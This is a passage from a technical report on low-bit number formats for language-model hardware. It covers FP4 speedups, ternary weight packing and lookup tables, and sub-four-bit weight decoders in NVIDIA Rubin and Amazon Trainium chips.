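This calculation assumes that the four-bit multiplications really ran three times as fast, but real programs seldom reach the peak. If they ran less than three times as fast, they must have made up more of the original time, and a further doubling would help more:

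| Actual speedup of the affected work | Share of original time | Gain from doubling its speed again |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11% | 2% |
| 2 times | 15% | 4% |
| 1.5 times | 22% | 9% |

The calculation also leaves out another change in the recipe, which reduced the precision of the data that GPUs send each other because communication had become a bottleneck once the arithmetic was faster. Some of the 8% may therefore come from communication, which would make the affected arithmetic an even smaller share. The formula also adds up times as if the steps ran one after another, but GPUs do some communication and arithmetic at the same time.

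Using four bits in more places would speed up training more than going below four bits. If the backward pass in the expert layers takes twice as long as the forward pass did in MXFP8, tripling its speed too would make training another 19% faster, compared with 2% from narrowing the forward pass below four bits. NVIDIA also rounded gradients to four bits when training Nemotron 3 Ultra, which suggests that the backward pass can use four bits.

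In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time writing answers for the training software to grade. This is ordinary decode, so the gain depends on memory as well as arithmetic. If the whole 20% gain came from arithmetic that ran three times as fast, that arithmetic had taken up 25% of the original time, and doubling its speed again would add about 5%. If the whole gain came from reading weights at 4.5 storage bits instead of 8.25, reading them had taken up 37% of the original time, and going to 2.5 storage bits would add about 12%. The actual further gain is probably between these two figures.

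*Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) describes another large training run, for Open Athena's 535-billion-parameter model, which reached 21.5% of its GPUs' peak arithmetic rate on one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU systems. If the matrix units had always run at full speed when active, they would have been idle almost four fifths of the time. Wojdyla lists communication, padding (filling unused slots with zeros) and inefficient software among the overheads that reduce the benefit of mixtures of experts.

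Immature software can cancel the gain. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight B200 GPUs. Using NVFP4 for the model's experts made generating answers faster, but training steps took longer than in BF16. The engineers attribute this to keeping the backward pass in BF16 and computing one of the scales as a separate operation. They have since written software that merges this operation into the multiplication, so the slowdown should be temporary.

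### Weights and caches in each decode step

When memory bandwidth limits decode, the time for one step is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{W + U \cdot C}{B},$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights, $U$ the number of users, $C$ the size of one user's key-value cache and $B$ the memory bandwidth.

Suppose the weights take up 56 gigabytes, about what 100 billion weights need in NVFP4, and each user's cache takes up 2 gigabytes. At 8 terabytes per second, a step for one user reads 58 gigabytes in 7.3 milliseconds. Halving the size of the weights reduces the total to 30 gigabytes and makes the step 1.9 times as fast. With 64 users, the caches add up to 128 gigabytes, so halving the size of the weights lowers the total only from 184 to 156 gigabytes and makes the step 1.2 times as fast.

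Two-bit values with NVFP4's scales would help slightly less, because the weights would shrink to 31 gigabytes instead of 28. The speedup would be 1.75 times for one user and 1.16 times for 64. For 64 users, halving the caches and leaving the weights unchanged would give a larger speedup of 1.5 times.

Using small batches and two-bit weights on Intel GPUs, Georganas and colleagues sped up matrix multiplications by up to 8 times, the ideal gain over 16-bit weights, and whole models by up to 6.7 times. If both figures came from the same model, the share of time spent outside the matrix multiplications rose from 3% at 16 bits to 19% at two.

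In mixtures of experts, weights matter more when there are many users. A conventional model reads the same weights however many users share the step, but in a mixture of experts different tokens use different experts, so the amount of weight data grows with the batch. Thinking Machines' earlier Inkling-Small, for example, uses 6 of 256 routed experts per token, according to the model card *Inkling Small MXFP4*. One token reads 2.3% of the experts. If users' tokens choose experts independently and equally often, 64 users together read about

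$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{6}{256}\right)^{64} \approx 78\%$$

of them. Each expert that the chip fetches then serves only about two tokens, compared with 64 for a weight in a conventional model.

The next table compares the conventional model above with a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion weights, which take up about 338 gigabytes in NVFP4. The table assumes that all the weights belong to experts, that each token uses 6 of the 256 experts, and that caches still take up 2 gigabytes per user. Such a model would need several GPUs, with their bandwidth added together.

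| Users | Speedup from halving the weights, conventional model | Speedup from halving the weights, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.66 |
| 8 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| 256 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, so data centers can gain more from two-bit weights than the conventional example suggests. This advantage shrinks with long contexts because larger caches dominate sooner.

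The formula also leaves out delays that don't depend on the amount of data. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but the delay before the first data arrive has not improved. It also describes TileRT, software that compiles an entire decode step into one continuously running program. On a server of B200 GPUs, TileRT produced up to 500 tokens per second for each user of the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5 in FP8. That was about three times as fast as conventional software on a newer 72-GPU system, without using fewer bits.

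### Measured gains from FP4

The research firm SemiAnalysis measures the speed of whole serving systems in its public benchmark, InferenceX. The firm's *Chip Precision Comparisons* lists 46 comparisons, each between number formats on the same chip. Each comparison shows how many tokens per second the chip produces with each format when every user receives tokens at a given speed.

Comparing throughput at a fixed speed per user can show more than a twofold gain from halving the bits. In the conventional example above, giving each user 100 tokens per second allows 10 milliseconds per step, enough to read 80 gigabytes. With 56 gigabytes of weights, there is time to read the caches of 12 users. With 28 gigabytes, there is time for 26, so throughput rises 2.2-fold. At 138 tokens per second, there is time for one user with the larger weights and 15 with the smaller. Near the highest speed the larger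 format can reach, its throughput approaches zero, so the ratio of the smaller format's throughput to the larger's can become arbitrarily large.

Away from that edge, FP4 usually gives 1.6 to 2.6 times the throughput of FP8. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B200 · Precision comparison* shows 1.6 to 1.7 times the throughput for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on the B200, at the three speeds it covers. On the newer B300, whose FP4 peak is three times its FP8 peak, the same model had 2.1 to 2.5 times the throughput in SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · B300 · Precision comparison*. The GLM 5 models had 2.4 to 2.6 times the throughput on that chip in SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · B300 · Precision comparison*.

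In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · GB200 NVL72 · Precision Comparison*, FP4 was 2.2 times as fast as FP8 at 75 tokens per second per user, 2.3 times at 120, and 4.9 times at 164. The last ratio shows the edge effect, since the FP8 system was handling only about 27 requests at 164, against 649 at 75. The ratios of 2.2 and 2.3 are better guides to the format's speedup in normal use.

Even the moderate ratios can reflect differences other than the number format, because SemiAnalysis uses the best available setup for each format. One side may use techniques that the other lacks, such as speculative decoding, in which the system guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them together. Software can also make FP4 slower than FP8. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · MI355X · Precision comparison*, AMD's MI355X produced 447 tokens per second per chip with FP8 but only 255 with FP4, both at 53 tokens per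 second per user. The chip has hardware for FP4, so immature software is the likely cause.

The gain from halving the bits once is also a poor predictor of the gain from halving them again. For Qwen 3.5 on the B300, SemiAnalysis found that going from BF16 to FP8 raised throughput by only 23–28%, although it doubles the chip's peak speed. Going from FP8 to FP4 more than doubled throughput. The difference may be partly because NVIDIA gave the B300 extra FP4 speed and partly because engineers worked to tune FP4 software. A two-bit format would at first lack both the extra hardware speed and the tuned software.

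### Memory capacity, chip count and communication

Peak speed doesn't reflect much of the benefit of using fewer bits, most importantly the memory this frees. In the example with 64 users, halving the size of the weights frees 28 gigabytes, enough for the caches of 14 more users. Each step would then take as long with 78 users as it did with 64, so the chip would produce 22% more tokens without slowing anyone's answer.

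Smaller weights also reduce the number of chips each copy of a model needs. According to vLLM (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 requires four GB300 GPUs in FP8, but the developers recommend two for FP4. With fewer GPUs, each one gets larger pieces of work, which keep its matrix units busier, and the GPUs exchange partial results less often.

Two-bit weights could take this further. LMSYS counts 656.5 billion of the 671 billion weights in DeepSeek-V3, which is built much like V3.2, as expert weights. At 2.5 bits of storage per weight, the experts would take up 205 gigabytes, and the remaining weights would take up another 29 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The whole model would then fit in the 288 gigabytes of a single GB300 GPU, with some room left for caches. The saving would depend on the experts staying accurate at two bits, but it would not require any two-bit multipliers.

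The practical value of memory capacity is harder to measure because newer chips usually improve several things at once. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that GB300 systems served the same four-bit DeepSeek-V4-Pro with up to 2.83 times the throughput of GB200 systems. SemiAnalysis attributes much of this gain to the GB300's larger memory, but the GB300 also has faster FP4 arithmetic. At the slowest speeds per user, its throughput was closer to 1.2 times that of the GB200.

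On smaller machines, memory capacity can determine whether a model runs at all. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a 26-billion-parameter model, stored mostly in NVFP4, that takes up about 20 gigabytes and runs on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, the weights alone would take up 53 gigabytes, more than the laptop has.

Narrower weights help communication less directly. When a mixture of experts is spread over many GPUs, the GPUs mainly send each other activations, which need more bits than weights do. Narrower weights don't shrink these messages, but they can reduce the number of GPUs that have to exchange them. Unlike higher peak throughput, this benefit is available to any chip that can unpack the weights quickly enough.

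## Software and chips that compute with ternary and binary weights

Ternary weights take up little memory and could also make arithmetic more efficient, because a chip can use them without a multiplier. In software, almost all of the measured speedup comes from the weights' smaller size. Circuits built for ternary weights save area and energy, but mostly compared with 16-bit multipliers.

### Packing ternary weights into bytes

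The simplest way to store a ternary weight is in two bits, which leaves one of the four codes unused. Packing five weights into a byte is more efficient, at 1.6 bits per weight, because their 3⁵ = 243 combinations fit into the byte's 256 values.

Unpacking such a byte would normally require repeated division by three, which is awkward for processors that handle many values in parallel. *How to pack ternary numbers in 8-bit bytes* (Compilade, 2024) describes a method that uses multiplication instead. The method is part of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. The software writes −1, 0 and +1 as the digits 0, 1 and 2, reads five of them as a base-3 number $n$, and stores $256n/243$, rounded up.

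For example, the weights 0, −1, 0, 1, −1 become the digits 1, 0, 1, 2, 0. As a base-3 number this is 96, and the stored byte is 102. To unpack it, the processor multiplies by 3 and gets 306, which is 1 × 256 + 50, so the first digit is 1. It then multiplies the remainder, 50, by 3 to get 150, so the second digit is 0. Three more steps give the remaining digits, 1, 2 and 0.

Five to a byte is close to ideal only if −1, 0 and +1 are equally common. Zeros are more common than that in most of the 29 ternary models that Georganas and colleagues examined, and in September 2026 they proposed a format called BITCOS that exploits this. One bit per weight records whether the weight is zero, and a further bit gives the sign of each nonzero weight. If a share $z$ of the weights is zero, the cost per weight is

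$$1 + (1 - z) = 2 - z \text{ bits}.$$

Three of the eight ternary weights in the earlier example are zero, so they need 8 + 5 = 13 bits, or 1.625 each. Five-to-a-byte packing also takes 1.625 bits per weight in blocks of 128, so the two methods break even at this share of zeros. BITCOS takes less space for 26 of the 29 models, and needs 1.485 bits per weight for the one with the most zeros (51.5%). The theoretical minimum at that share is also about 1.485 bits, so better packing could save almost nothing more.

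The gain in speed is modest. For one user, BITCOS decoded at most 1.18 times as fast as Intel's own two-bit software on CPUs (general-purpose processors) and at most 1.27 times as fast on GPUs. On an eight-core laptop CPU it was slower, because unpacking the weights took longer than reading them. In a test with 40% zeros, it read 29 gigabytes per second, while the two-bit software read 75.

Training can make the weights even smaller by forcing the zeros into a fixed pattern. Georganas and colleagues describe a method called Sherry that allows exactly one zero in every four weights. Each group of four then has 4 × 2³ = 32 possible combinations, which fit into five bits, or 1.25 bits per weight. Restricting the zeros can reduce accuracy, however. Sparse-BitNet, which also imposes a pattern of zeros, lost 0.8 to 3.8 points compared with ordinary ternary models.

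### Adding, skipping and looking up

The direct way to compute with ternary weights is to add, subtract or skip each activation, as in the earlier example. Skipping is hard to exploit on existing chips because the zero weights are scattered and the software has to track their positions. Georganas and colleagues cite one attempt that needed 75–88% of the weights to be zero to beat ordinary matrix multiplication on a GPU, well above the share in real ternary models.

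Lookup tables save work in a different way. Each activation is used with every row of the weight matrix, so the same sums come up again and again. Three activations can meet only 27 patterns of ternary weights, and the software can compute all the possible sums once and then look them up. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bitnet.cpp*, store only 14 of the 27 sums, because reversing all the signs in a pattern just reverses the sign of the sum. For the activations 50, −20 and 90, the table is:

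| Weights | Sum | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, −1, 1 | 160 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 90 | 1, 0, −1 | −40 |
| 0, 1, −1 | −110 | 1, 0, 0 | 50 |
| 0, 1, 0 | −20 | 1, 0, 1 | 140 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 70 | 1, 1, −1 | −60 |
| 1, −1, −1 | −20 | 1, 1, 0 | 30 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 70 | 1, 1, 1 | 120 |

In the earlier example, the first row of weights starts with 0, −1, 0. The software looks up 0, 1, 0, finds −20 and reverses the sign to get 20. The second row starts with −1, 1, 0, so the software looks up 1, −1, 0, finds 70 and reverses the sign to get −70. Adding the fourth activation, 30, to each gives 50 and −40, the same results as direct addition.

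Storing three ternary weights takes a four-bit table index and one sign bit, or 1.67 bits per weight. Groups of three also suit current CPUs, which have an instruction that looks up values in a 16-entry table.

Building this table takes ten additions, because each longer sum can reuse a shorter one. The table method then needs one more addition per row, or 4,096 for a matrix with 4,096 rows. Adding all three activations separately would take 12,288 additions, or about 7,400 if the chip skipped the 40% of weights that are typically zero. The table therefore saves almost half of the additions even compared with perfect skipping, but this helps only if lookups take little time and energy.

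### Lookup tables in software

*T-MAC* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes a table lookup method for CPUs that works with any number of bits per weight. It splits a two-bit weight matrix into two one-bit matrices, looks up the sums for groups of four one-bit weights, and combines the results, so the work is proportional to the number of bits. Conventional software, by contrast, may not get any faster below four bits. On a Surface laptop, llama.cpp slowed from 10.6 to 9.4 tokens per second when a seven-billion-parameter Llama model went from four-bit to two-bit weights, because unpacking the weights took too long. With the same change, T-MAC sped up from 21.6 to 31.8 tokens per second.

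T-MAC also used less energy than llama.cpp. Running the two-bit model on the CPU of a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices, T-MAC used 0.66 joules per token. llama.cpp used 2.12 joules on the same CPU and 1.54 on the built-in GPU, although the GPU was faster.

Bitnet.cpp is Microsoft's software for ternary models, and it includes both the three-activation tables and a simpler method that stores two-bit weights and multiplies them in the usual way. Wang and colleagues compared these with other software on models of seven billion parameters. The speeds are in tokens per second for a single user:

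| Method | Bits per weight | Intel laptop CPU | Apple M2 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 16 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| Four-bit weights (llama.cpp) | 4.5 | 9.1 | 39.5 |
| T-MAC | 2 | 12.3 | 53.4 |
| Bitnet.cpp, multiplication | 2 | 20.6 | 54.7 |
| Bitnet.cpp, tables | 1.67 | 20.7 | 55.4 |

Bitnet.cpp's headline speedup of up to 6.25 times is relative to 16-bit weights. Compared with four-bit weights, it was 2.3 times as fast on the Intel CPU and 1.4 times as fast on the Apple one. Lookup tables and ordinary multiplication were about equally fast, so the speedup over four bits came mainly from reading less data. Current CPUs are also better suited to multiplication. On one Intel CPU, a multiply-and-add instruction took 3.8 nanoseconds, while a lookup with the addition and conversion that must follow took 6.2.

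The quality of the software can matter as much as the format. In their earlier work on two-bit models, Georganas and colleagues found that their four-bit software was faster than bitnet.cpp on a desktop CPU for a one-billion-parameter model, and equally fast for an eight-billion-parameter model. Their two-bit software was 1.7 times as fast as bitnet.cpp for the larger model, and so about 1.7 times as fast as their four-bit software. Comparing programs by the same developers probably gives a fairer estimate of the gain from halving the bits on a CPU than comparing programs by different developers.

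Lookup tables work poorly on current GPUs. Wei and colleagues found that an existing table program took 1.75 to 2.34 times as long on NVIDIA's A100 as software that expands the weights and multiplies them. *LUT Tensor Core* (Mo, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a GPU's fastest memory is too small for the tables, and that in its shared memory many threads try to read from the same place at once. With large batches, the table program was slower by several orders of magnitude.

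### Chips built for lookup tables

Mo and colleagues therefore designed a GPU matrix unit with the tables built in. The software computes each table once for the whole chip, whereas a simpler design would have recomputed it more than 3,000 times for one large matrix. The unit is elongated so that many columns of weights can share a table. It natively supports weights of one, two or four bits with 8-bit or 16-bit activations, so narrow weights don't require narrow activations. The unit needs only a sixth to a quarter of the area and power of a conventional one, and a simulated GPU that used it ran low-bit models 2.1 to 5.5 times as fast.

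*TENET*, by Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), describes a complete accelerator for ternary models on small devices. It stores five weights per byte, and a hardware decoder expands every 64 bytes to 80 before they reach the matrix units. The developers made two prototypes, a custom chip and an FPGA (a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture). The custom chip was 2.7 times as fast as an A100 on average and 21.1 times as energy-efficient. The FPGA was 4.3 times as energy-efficient as the A100. These comparisons use small batches, which leave most of an A100's multipliers idle. TENET also skips some activations and parts of attention, so not all of the gain comes from ternary weights.

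Other ternary accelerators built on FPGAs include *TeLLMe* (2025), which uses lookup tables for both prefill and decode, and *TerEffic* (2025). FPGAs suit such experiments because a developer can build unusual arithmetic without paying for a new chip.

Slim-Llama, a 2025 chip manufactured in a 28-nanometre process, performs 189.8 trillion operations per second per watt with binary or ternary weights, according to *Hardware Generation and Exploration of Lookup Table-Based Accelerators* (Geens, Heldens and colleagues, 2026).

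Geens and colleagues also wrote a program that generates table-based circuits, which allowed them to compare designs on equal terms. They estimated the area of three units for ternary weights and 16-bit activations in a 16-nanometre process:

| Method | Area | Relative to tables |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the weights and multiply | 0.268 mm² | 2.23 |
| Add, subtract or skip | 0.197 mm² | 1.64 |
| Lookup tables for three activations | 0.120 mm² | 1 |

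With 8-bit integer activations, the tables had almost no advantage over adding, subtracting or skipping. An 8-bit adder is so small that the circuits for selecting a table entry and reversing its sign are about as large as the adders they replace. Most ternary models use 8-bit activations, so the simpler design without tables is nearly as good for them. The tables are more useful with 16-bit floating-point activations, but those activations need a larger circuit to begin with.

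### Larger batches and a four-bit baseline

Most of these comparisons provide little evidence about data centers, because they involve one or a few users and the baselines are 16-bit multipliers or the A100, a 2020 chip without FP4 arithmetic. A new data-center chip would have to compete with native four-bit arithmetic at large batch sizes.

A rough estimate shows how much the batch size matters. Take a conventional model with 100 billion weights on a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second and has the GB300's peak speeds, 15 PFLOPS in NVFP4 and 5 PFLOPS in MXFP8. The four-bit version uses NVFP4 for weights and activations. The ternary version stores its weights at 1.75 bits and expands them to 8 bits, because its activations have 8 bits. If unpacking is free and the key-value cache is left out, one decode step takes:

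| Tokens processed at once | Four-bit model | Ternary model | Speedup from ternary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 ms | 2.7 ms | 2.6 |
| 128 | 7.0 ms | 5.1 ms | 1.4 |
| 256 | 7.0 ms | 10.2 ms | 0.7 |
| 1,024 | 13.7 ms | 41.0 ms | 0.3 |

The ternary model is slower than the four-bit model when processing more than about 176 tokens at once. Prefill usually processes far more, so long prompts would take three times as long. Caches would also reduce the ternary model's gain in small batches, because both models have to read them.

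Four-bit activations would remove this disadvantage. FP4 can represent −1, 0 and +1 exactly, so a chip could expand ternary weights to FP4 and multiply them at full four-bit speed. BitNet v2 suggests that ternary models can learn to work with such activations, though not yet at large sizes. The ternary model would then run at least as fast as the four-bit one, but it would be faster only when memory, rather than arithmetic, limited speed. To make it faster when arithmetic is the limit, a chip would need ternary units that perform more operations per second than FP4 multipliers in the same area. Comparisons with 16-bit multipliers don't show whether that is possible.

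### Narrow arithmetic that GPUs have already had

Some earlier data-center GPUs could multiply numbers narrower than four bits. NVIDIA's Turing generation of 2018 introduced four-bit integer and experimental one-bit modes in its matrix units, and the Ampere generation kept them. NVIDIA lists the peak speed of the A100, an Ampere GPU, as 624 trillion operations per second for eight-bit integers, 1,248 trillion for four-bit integers and 4,992 trillion for single bits.

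The one-bit mode needs no multipliers. If the bits 1 and 0 stand for +1 and −1, the product of two values is +1 when their bits match and −1 when they differ. The chip therefore compares two rows of $n$ bits, counts the $d$ positions where they differ, and computes their dot product as $n - 2d$. For 1011 and 1101, two of the four bits differ, so the dot product is 4 − 2 × 2 = 0.

The A100's peak throughput doubles from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic and quadruples from 4-bit to 1-bit. Native arithmetic below four bits can therefore greatly increase a data-center chip's peak throughput. But the A100's one-bit mode requires both weights and activations to be one bit, which rules out nearly all language models, including BitNet.

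The specifications of the next-generation H100 list neither mode. Its matrix units gained FP8 instead, and four-bit arithmetic returned as FP4 in Blackwell. Nvidia most likely left out the old modes because few customers used them. Four-bit integers lose too much accuracy when a long row of activations shares one scale, and the older hardware did not support the small blocks, each with its own scale, that now make four-bit activations workable.

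Intel's recent Xe2 GPUs can multiply two-bit weights by 8-bit activations directly, which saves the work of unpacking the weights, but they do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, according to Georganas and colleagues. When a laptop version processed 1,024 tokens at once, the two-bit software reached 47 trillion operations per second, compared with 53 trillion for ordinary 8-bit software, because it also had to round the activations.

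### Taalas's hard-wired model

The start-up Taalas builds a model's weights directly into a chip's circuits. The chip can run only that model, but it does not need to fetch the weights from memory. Taalas presented its first such chip in February 2026. It contains Llama-3.1-8B and generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. BitROM, a research design from 2025, similarly keeps ternary weights in read-only memory on the chip.

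Taalas had an unusually strong reason to use few bits, because every stored bit takes up chip area. It also didn't need to follow the formats of existing GPUs. It chose a mixture of three-bit and six-bit weights, and acknowledged that the model gave somewhat worse answers than it did on GPUs. For its second generation, it announced a switch to standard four-bit floating-point numbers.

This is evidence only that three bits were too few for that model. Small models lose more accuracy than large ones when their weights are rounded, and a model trained for three bits might have done better. A standard format also makes it easier to use the four-bit weights that developers already publish. Still, the company moved from three bits to four even though it could choose any bit width and each extra bit takes more silicon.

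### Which would have to come first, models or chips

Chipmakers have little reason to build ternary hardware until large ternary models exist, and laboratories have less reason to train such models without the hardware.

The A100's one-bit mode suggests that hardware support alone does not get a number format adopted. The GPU had four times as much one-bit as four-bit throughput, but no important language models came to depend on the one-bit mode. FP4 did much better. NVIDIA announced it for Blackwell in 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released gpt-oss, and by the time of that release customers could already convert existing models to FP4 with little loss. A ternary model, by contrast, needs substantial retraining to stay accurate, so ternary units would go unused until laboratories had done that work.

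The lack of chips is also a weaker obstacle for laboratories than the circular argument implies. A large ternary model would save memory on the GPUs they already own, and with small batches it could decode up to about 2.6 times as fast as a four-bit model. If it were as accurate, these gains would justify training it, at least for services where users pay for speed. The more important gap is therefore the lack of evidence that a large ternary model can match a four-bit one on difficult tasks. A model that did so would also give chipmakers a reason to build chips for ternary weights.

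## Chips that store weights below four bits and multiply in wider formats

Chipmakers have been more willing to build decoders for weights below four bits than multipliers for them. NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, can read one input of a matrix multiplication as three-bit codes. Amazon's upcoming Trainium 4 has a decoder for weights of one to six bits. Both chips convert the codes to eight-bit numbers before multiplying, so the codes are a form of compressed storage that hardware unpacks instead of software.

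### What a decoder can speed up

A chip with such a decoder moves packed weights from main memory to on-chip memory and expands them only on their way into the matrix unit. A chip that reads 8 terabytes per second needs 7.0 milliseconds to read 100 billion weights in NVFP4. It would need 4.7 milliseconds at exactly three bits per weight and 3.1 milliseconds at exactly two.

As with any compressed storage, the matrix unit's peak throughput stays the same, so long prompts take as long as before.

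A matrix unit can accept only a certain number of weights per clock cycle, however few bits they took up in memory. Once memory delivers weights as fast as the unit can accept them, storing them in fewer bits saves space but no more time.

### Small tables in Rubin and Trainium 3

Balın describes Rubin's three-bit instruction, citing NVIDIA's documentation. Each code selects one of eight values from a table, and each slice of eight columns has its own table. The values are in E4M3, an eight-bit format with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits. For Gaussian weights, a programmer could fill the table with ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.375 and ±2.25. If the codes run from the lowest value to the highest, 101 stands for 0.75.

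The table takes up only eight bytes, so weights need about a third less memory than in NVFP4 if many of them share it. But each code stands for a single weight, which limits the format to 2.43 effective bits on Gaussian data, compared with 3.39 for NVFP4. A separate table for each slice may help where weights differ in scale, but most models would probably still need retraining to stay accurate.

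The instruction's speed is unclear. Balın doesn't report it, and NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2026), which accompanied a July preview of its programming software, forbade developers to publish performance data from the preview. Software support also looks thin. NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1* covers the first two releases of the company's matrix library that support Rubin. It lists faster emulation of 64-bit arithmetic on Rubin among their new features, but not three-bit multiplication. *NVIDIA Rubin*, a list of functions in Triton, a popular language for programming GPUs, includes new operations for FP8 and FP4 but none specifically for the three-bit table. Programmers who want to use the table may therefore have to write low-level code.

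Amazon's Trainium 3 has a similar table for four-bit weights. When it expands MXFP4 to MXFP8, the programmer can choose the value each of the sixteen codes stands for. These values can be better than FP4's, and on Gaussian data the best sixteen raise the effective bits from 3.15 to 3.36. Memory use stays the same, because every code still takes four bits.

### How Trainium 4 decodes a weight

Trainium 4 uses Balın's trellis code, CPTC, in which each weight depends on the bits stored for its neighbours as well as on its own. The decoder keeps the latest 16 bits of the stored stream as its state and calculates a weight from them. Suppose the weights have four bits each and the state is 0001 0010 0011 0100, or 4,660 in decimal. Balın recommends the coefficients 27,256 and 34,255 for this width.

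1. The decoder multiplies the state by each coefficient and keeps the lowest 16 bits of each product. This gives 4,192 and 48,140.
2. It takes the top six bits of each result, which is the same as dividing by 1,024 and rounding down. This gives 4 and 47.
3. It adds them and looks up position 51 in a table of values.

With Balın's basic rule for filling the table, position 51 holds about −0.44, in units of the weights' standard deviation. (The final tables differ slightly because an optimization step adjusts every entry.)

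For the next weight, the decoder shifts the state four bits to the right and puts the new weight's code at the top. If that code is 1001, the state becomes 1001 0001 0010 0011, or 37,155, and the same steps give 33 + 34 = 67. The table has 127 positions, but the second half mirrors the first with the signs reversed, so the chip stores only 64 one-byte entries. For position 67, the decoder reads its mirror, position 59, and reverses the sign, which gives about 0.15.

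The encoder could choose from sixteen codes for this second weight. Each code leads to a different position between 7 and 91, and the values at those positions range from about −2.4 to 1.0. Different earlier codes would have led to a different set of sixteen positions.

Adding two numbers makes a small table work better for bell-shaped data because, as with the sum of two dice, middle results are common and extreme ones rare. The entries at the ends of the table come up for only about one state in 4,096, so they can hold values far from zero without wasting many codes. The outermost value is about 3.7 standard deviations from zero. If all 127 positions were equally common, it would be 2.66 standard deviations from zero, and weights beyond that would have large errors.

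A matrix unit needs many copies of the decoder working in parallel, so each copy has to be small. Of the older trellis codes that Balın tested, only one is slightly more accurate at four bits, and it needs a table of at least eight kilobytes. Amazon's engineers also avoided full 16-bit multipliers by exploiting the overlap between neighbouring states. If $x_{t+1}$ is the 16-bit product for the next weight, $a$ the coefficient, $c_t$ the current state's lowest code and $K$ the number of bits per weight, then

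$$x_t = (2^K x_{t+1} + a\,c_t) \bmod 2^{16}.$$

In the example, the first product for the second weight is 34,408, and the first state ends in the code 0100, or 4. The formula gives 16 × 34,408 + 27,256 × 4 = 659,552, whose lowest 16 bits are 4,192, as before. Each step then needs only a shift, an addition and a multiplication by a code of at most six bits. The circuit for that multiplication is about three eighths the size of a full multiplier.

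Each lane of the decoder produces eight weights per cycle. Weights of up to four bits load as fast as the chip's own FP4 format, and weights of five or six bits load as fast as FP8. Balın calls the decoder's area negligible compared with the matrix unit's but gives no figure.

The chip loads two-bit weights into its matrix unit no faster than four-bit ones, so the gain from going below four bits comes entirely from reading less data from main memory. A decode step at two bits could approach twice its four-bit speed only if the matrix unit can load weights about twice as fast as main memory delivers four-bit weights. The equal loading speed also doesn't show that the chip multiplies the expanded weights at its full FP4 rate, which would matter for long prompts and large batches.

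### Accuracy at four, three and two bits

Balın rounded the weights of two Llama 3.1 models with CPTC, without retraining, and measured how far the rounded models' predictions diverged from those of the originals. The test averages cover five short benchmarks.

| Bits per weight | Effective bits | Divergence, 8B | Divergence, 70B | Test average, 8B | Test average, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | – | 0 | 0 | 71.4% | 77.1% |
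| 4 | 3.93 | 0.0095 | 0.0227 | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.0387 | 0.0845 | 70.5% | 76.6% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 0.2202 | 0.3176 | 67.4% | 74.5% |

The larger model diverges more from its original at every width, but its test scores drop less at three and two bits. Its three-bit version scores within half a point of the original. Short benchmarks tend to miss the damage that rounding does to long reasoning, so rounding to two bits probably does more harm than these scores show.

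CPTC's divergence was lower than that of QTIP, the earlier trellis code, at all three widths, but only by 1–5% against QTIP's better variant. CPTC's main advantage is therefore its low-overhead decoder rather than its accuracy.

Balın's main results for these models cover only trellis codes, but a customer considering the decoder would also want a comparison with NVFP4. NVFP4's divergence can be roughly estimated, because divergence depends closely on effective bits. Based on the 70-billion-parameter model's results, a format with NVFP4's 3.39 effective bits would have a divergence of about 0.047. Four-bit CPTC would have half that divergence and use 11% less memory than NVFP4. Three-bit CPTC would use a third less memory than NVFP4, but have about 1.8 times the divergence. These estimates assume that the weights are rotated to make them Gaussian for both formats.

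The study's test models are a weakness. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the study tests only one newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, in a single preliminary run. Balın leaves mixture-of-experts models to future work, although their experts are the obvious candidates for fewer bits. The rotation also adds computation for every token.

Balın measured encoding speed on Trainium 4 only in simulation. With the full 16-bit state, one simulated chip encodes 69 million values per second, enough to encode an eight-billion-parameter model in under two minutes. With a 10-bit state, it encodes 4.6 billion values per second but loses about 0.1 effective bits at four bits per weight. The faster setting matters for key-value caches, which the chip would have to encode while a model runs.

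Amazon announced Trainium 4 in December 2025. In November 2026, Balın wrote that the design had passed its timing checks and was ready for production, but gave no delivery date. Manufacturing and testing a large chip can take most of a year, so customers may not get Trainium 4 before the second half of 2027.

### The same code without the circuit

Software can also decode CPTC on existing processors. Balın timed the weight multiplications of Llama 3.1 8B for one token, using four-bit CPTC and an INT4 program of the same design:

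| Processor | 16-bit weights | INT4 | CPTC | CPTC's speed relative to INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L40S | 19.08 ms | 5.12 ms | 5.24 ms | 0.98 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 5.51 ms | 2.11 ms | 3.40 ms | 0.62 |
| AMD Zen 4, 64 cores | 51.9 ms | 13.3 ms | 13.6 ms | 0.98 |
| AWS Graviton5, 96 cores | 36.0 ms | 8.6 ms | 8.9 ms | 0.97 |

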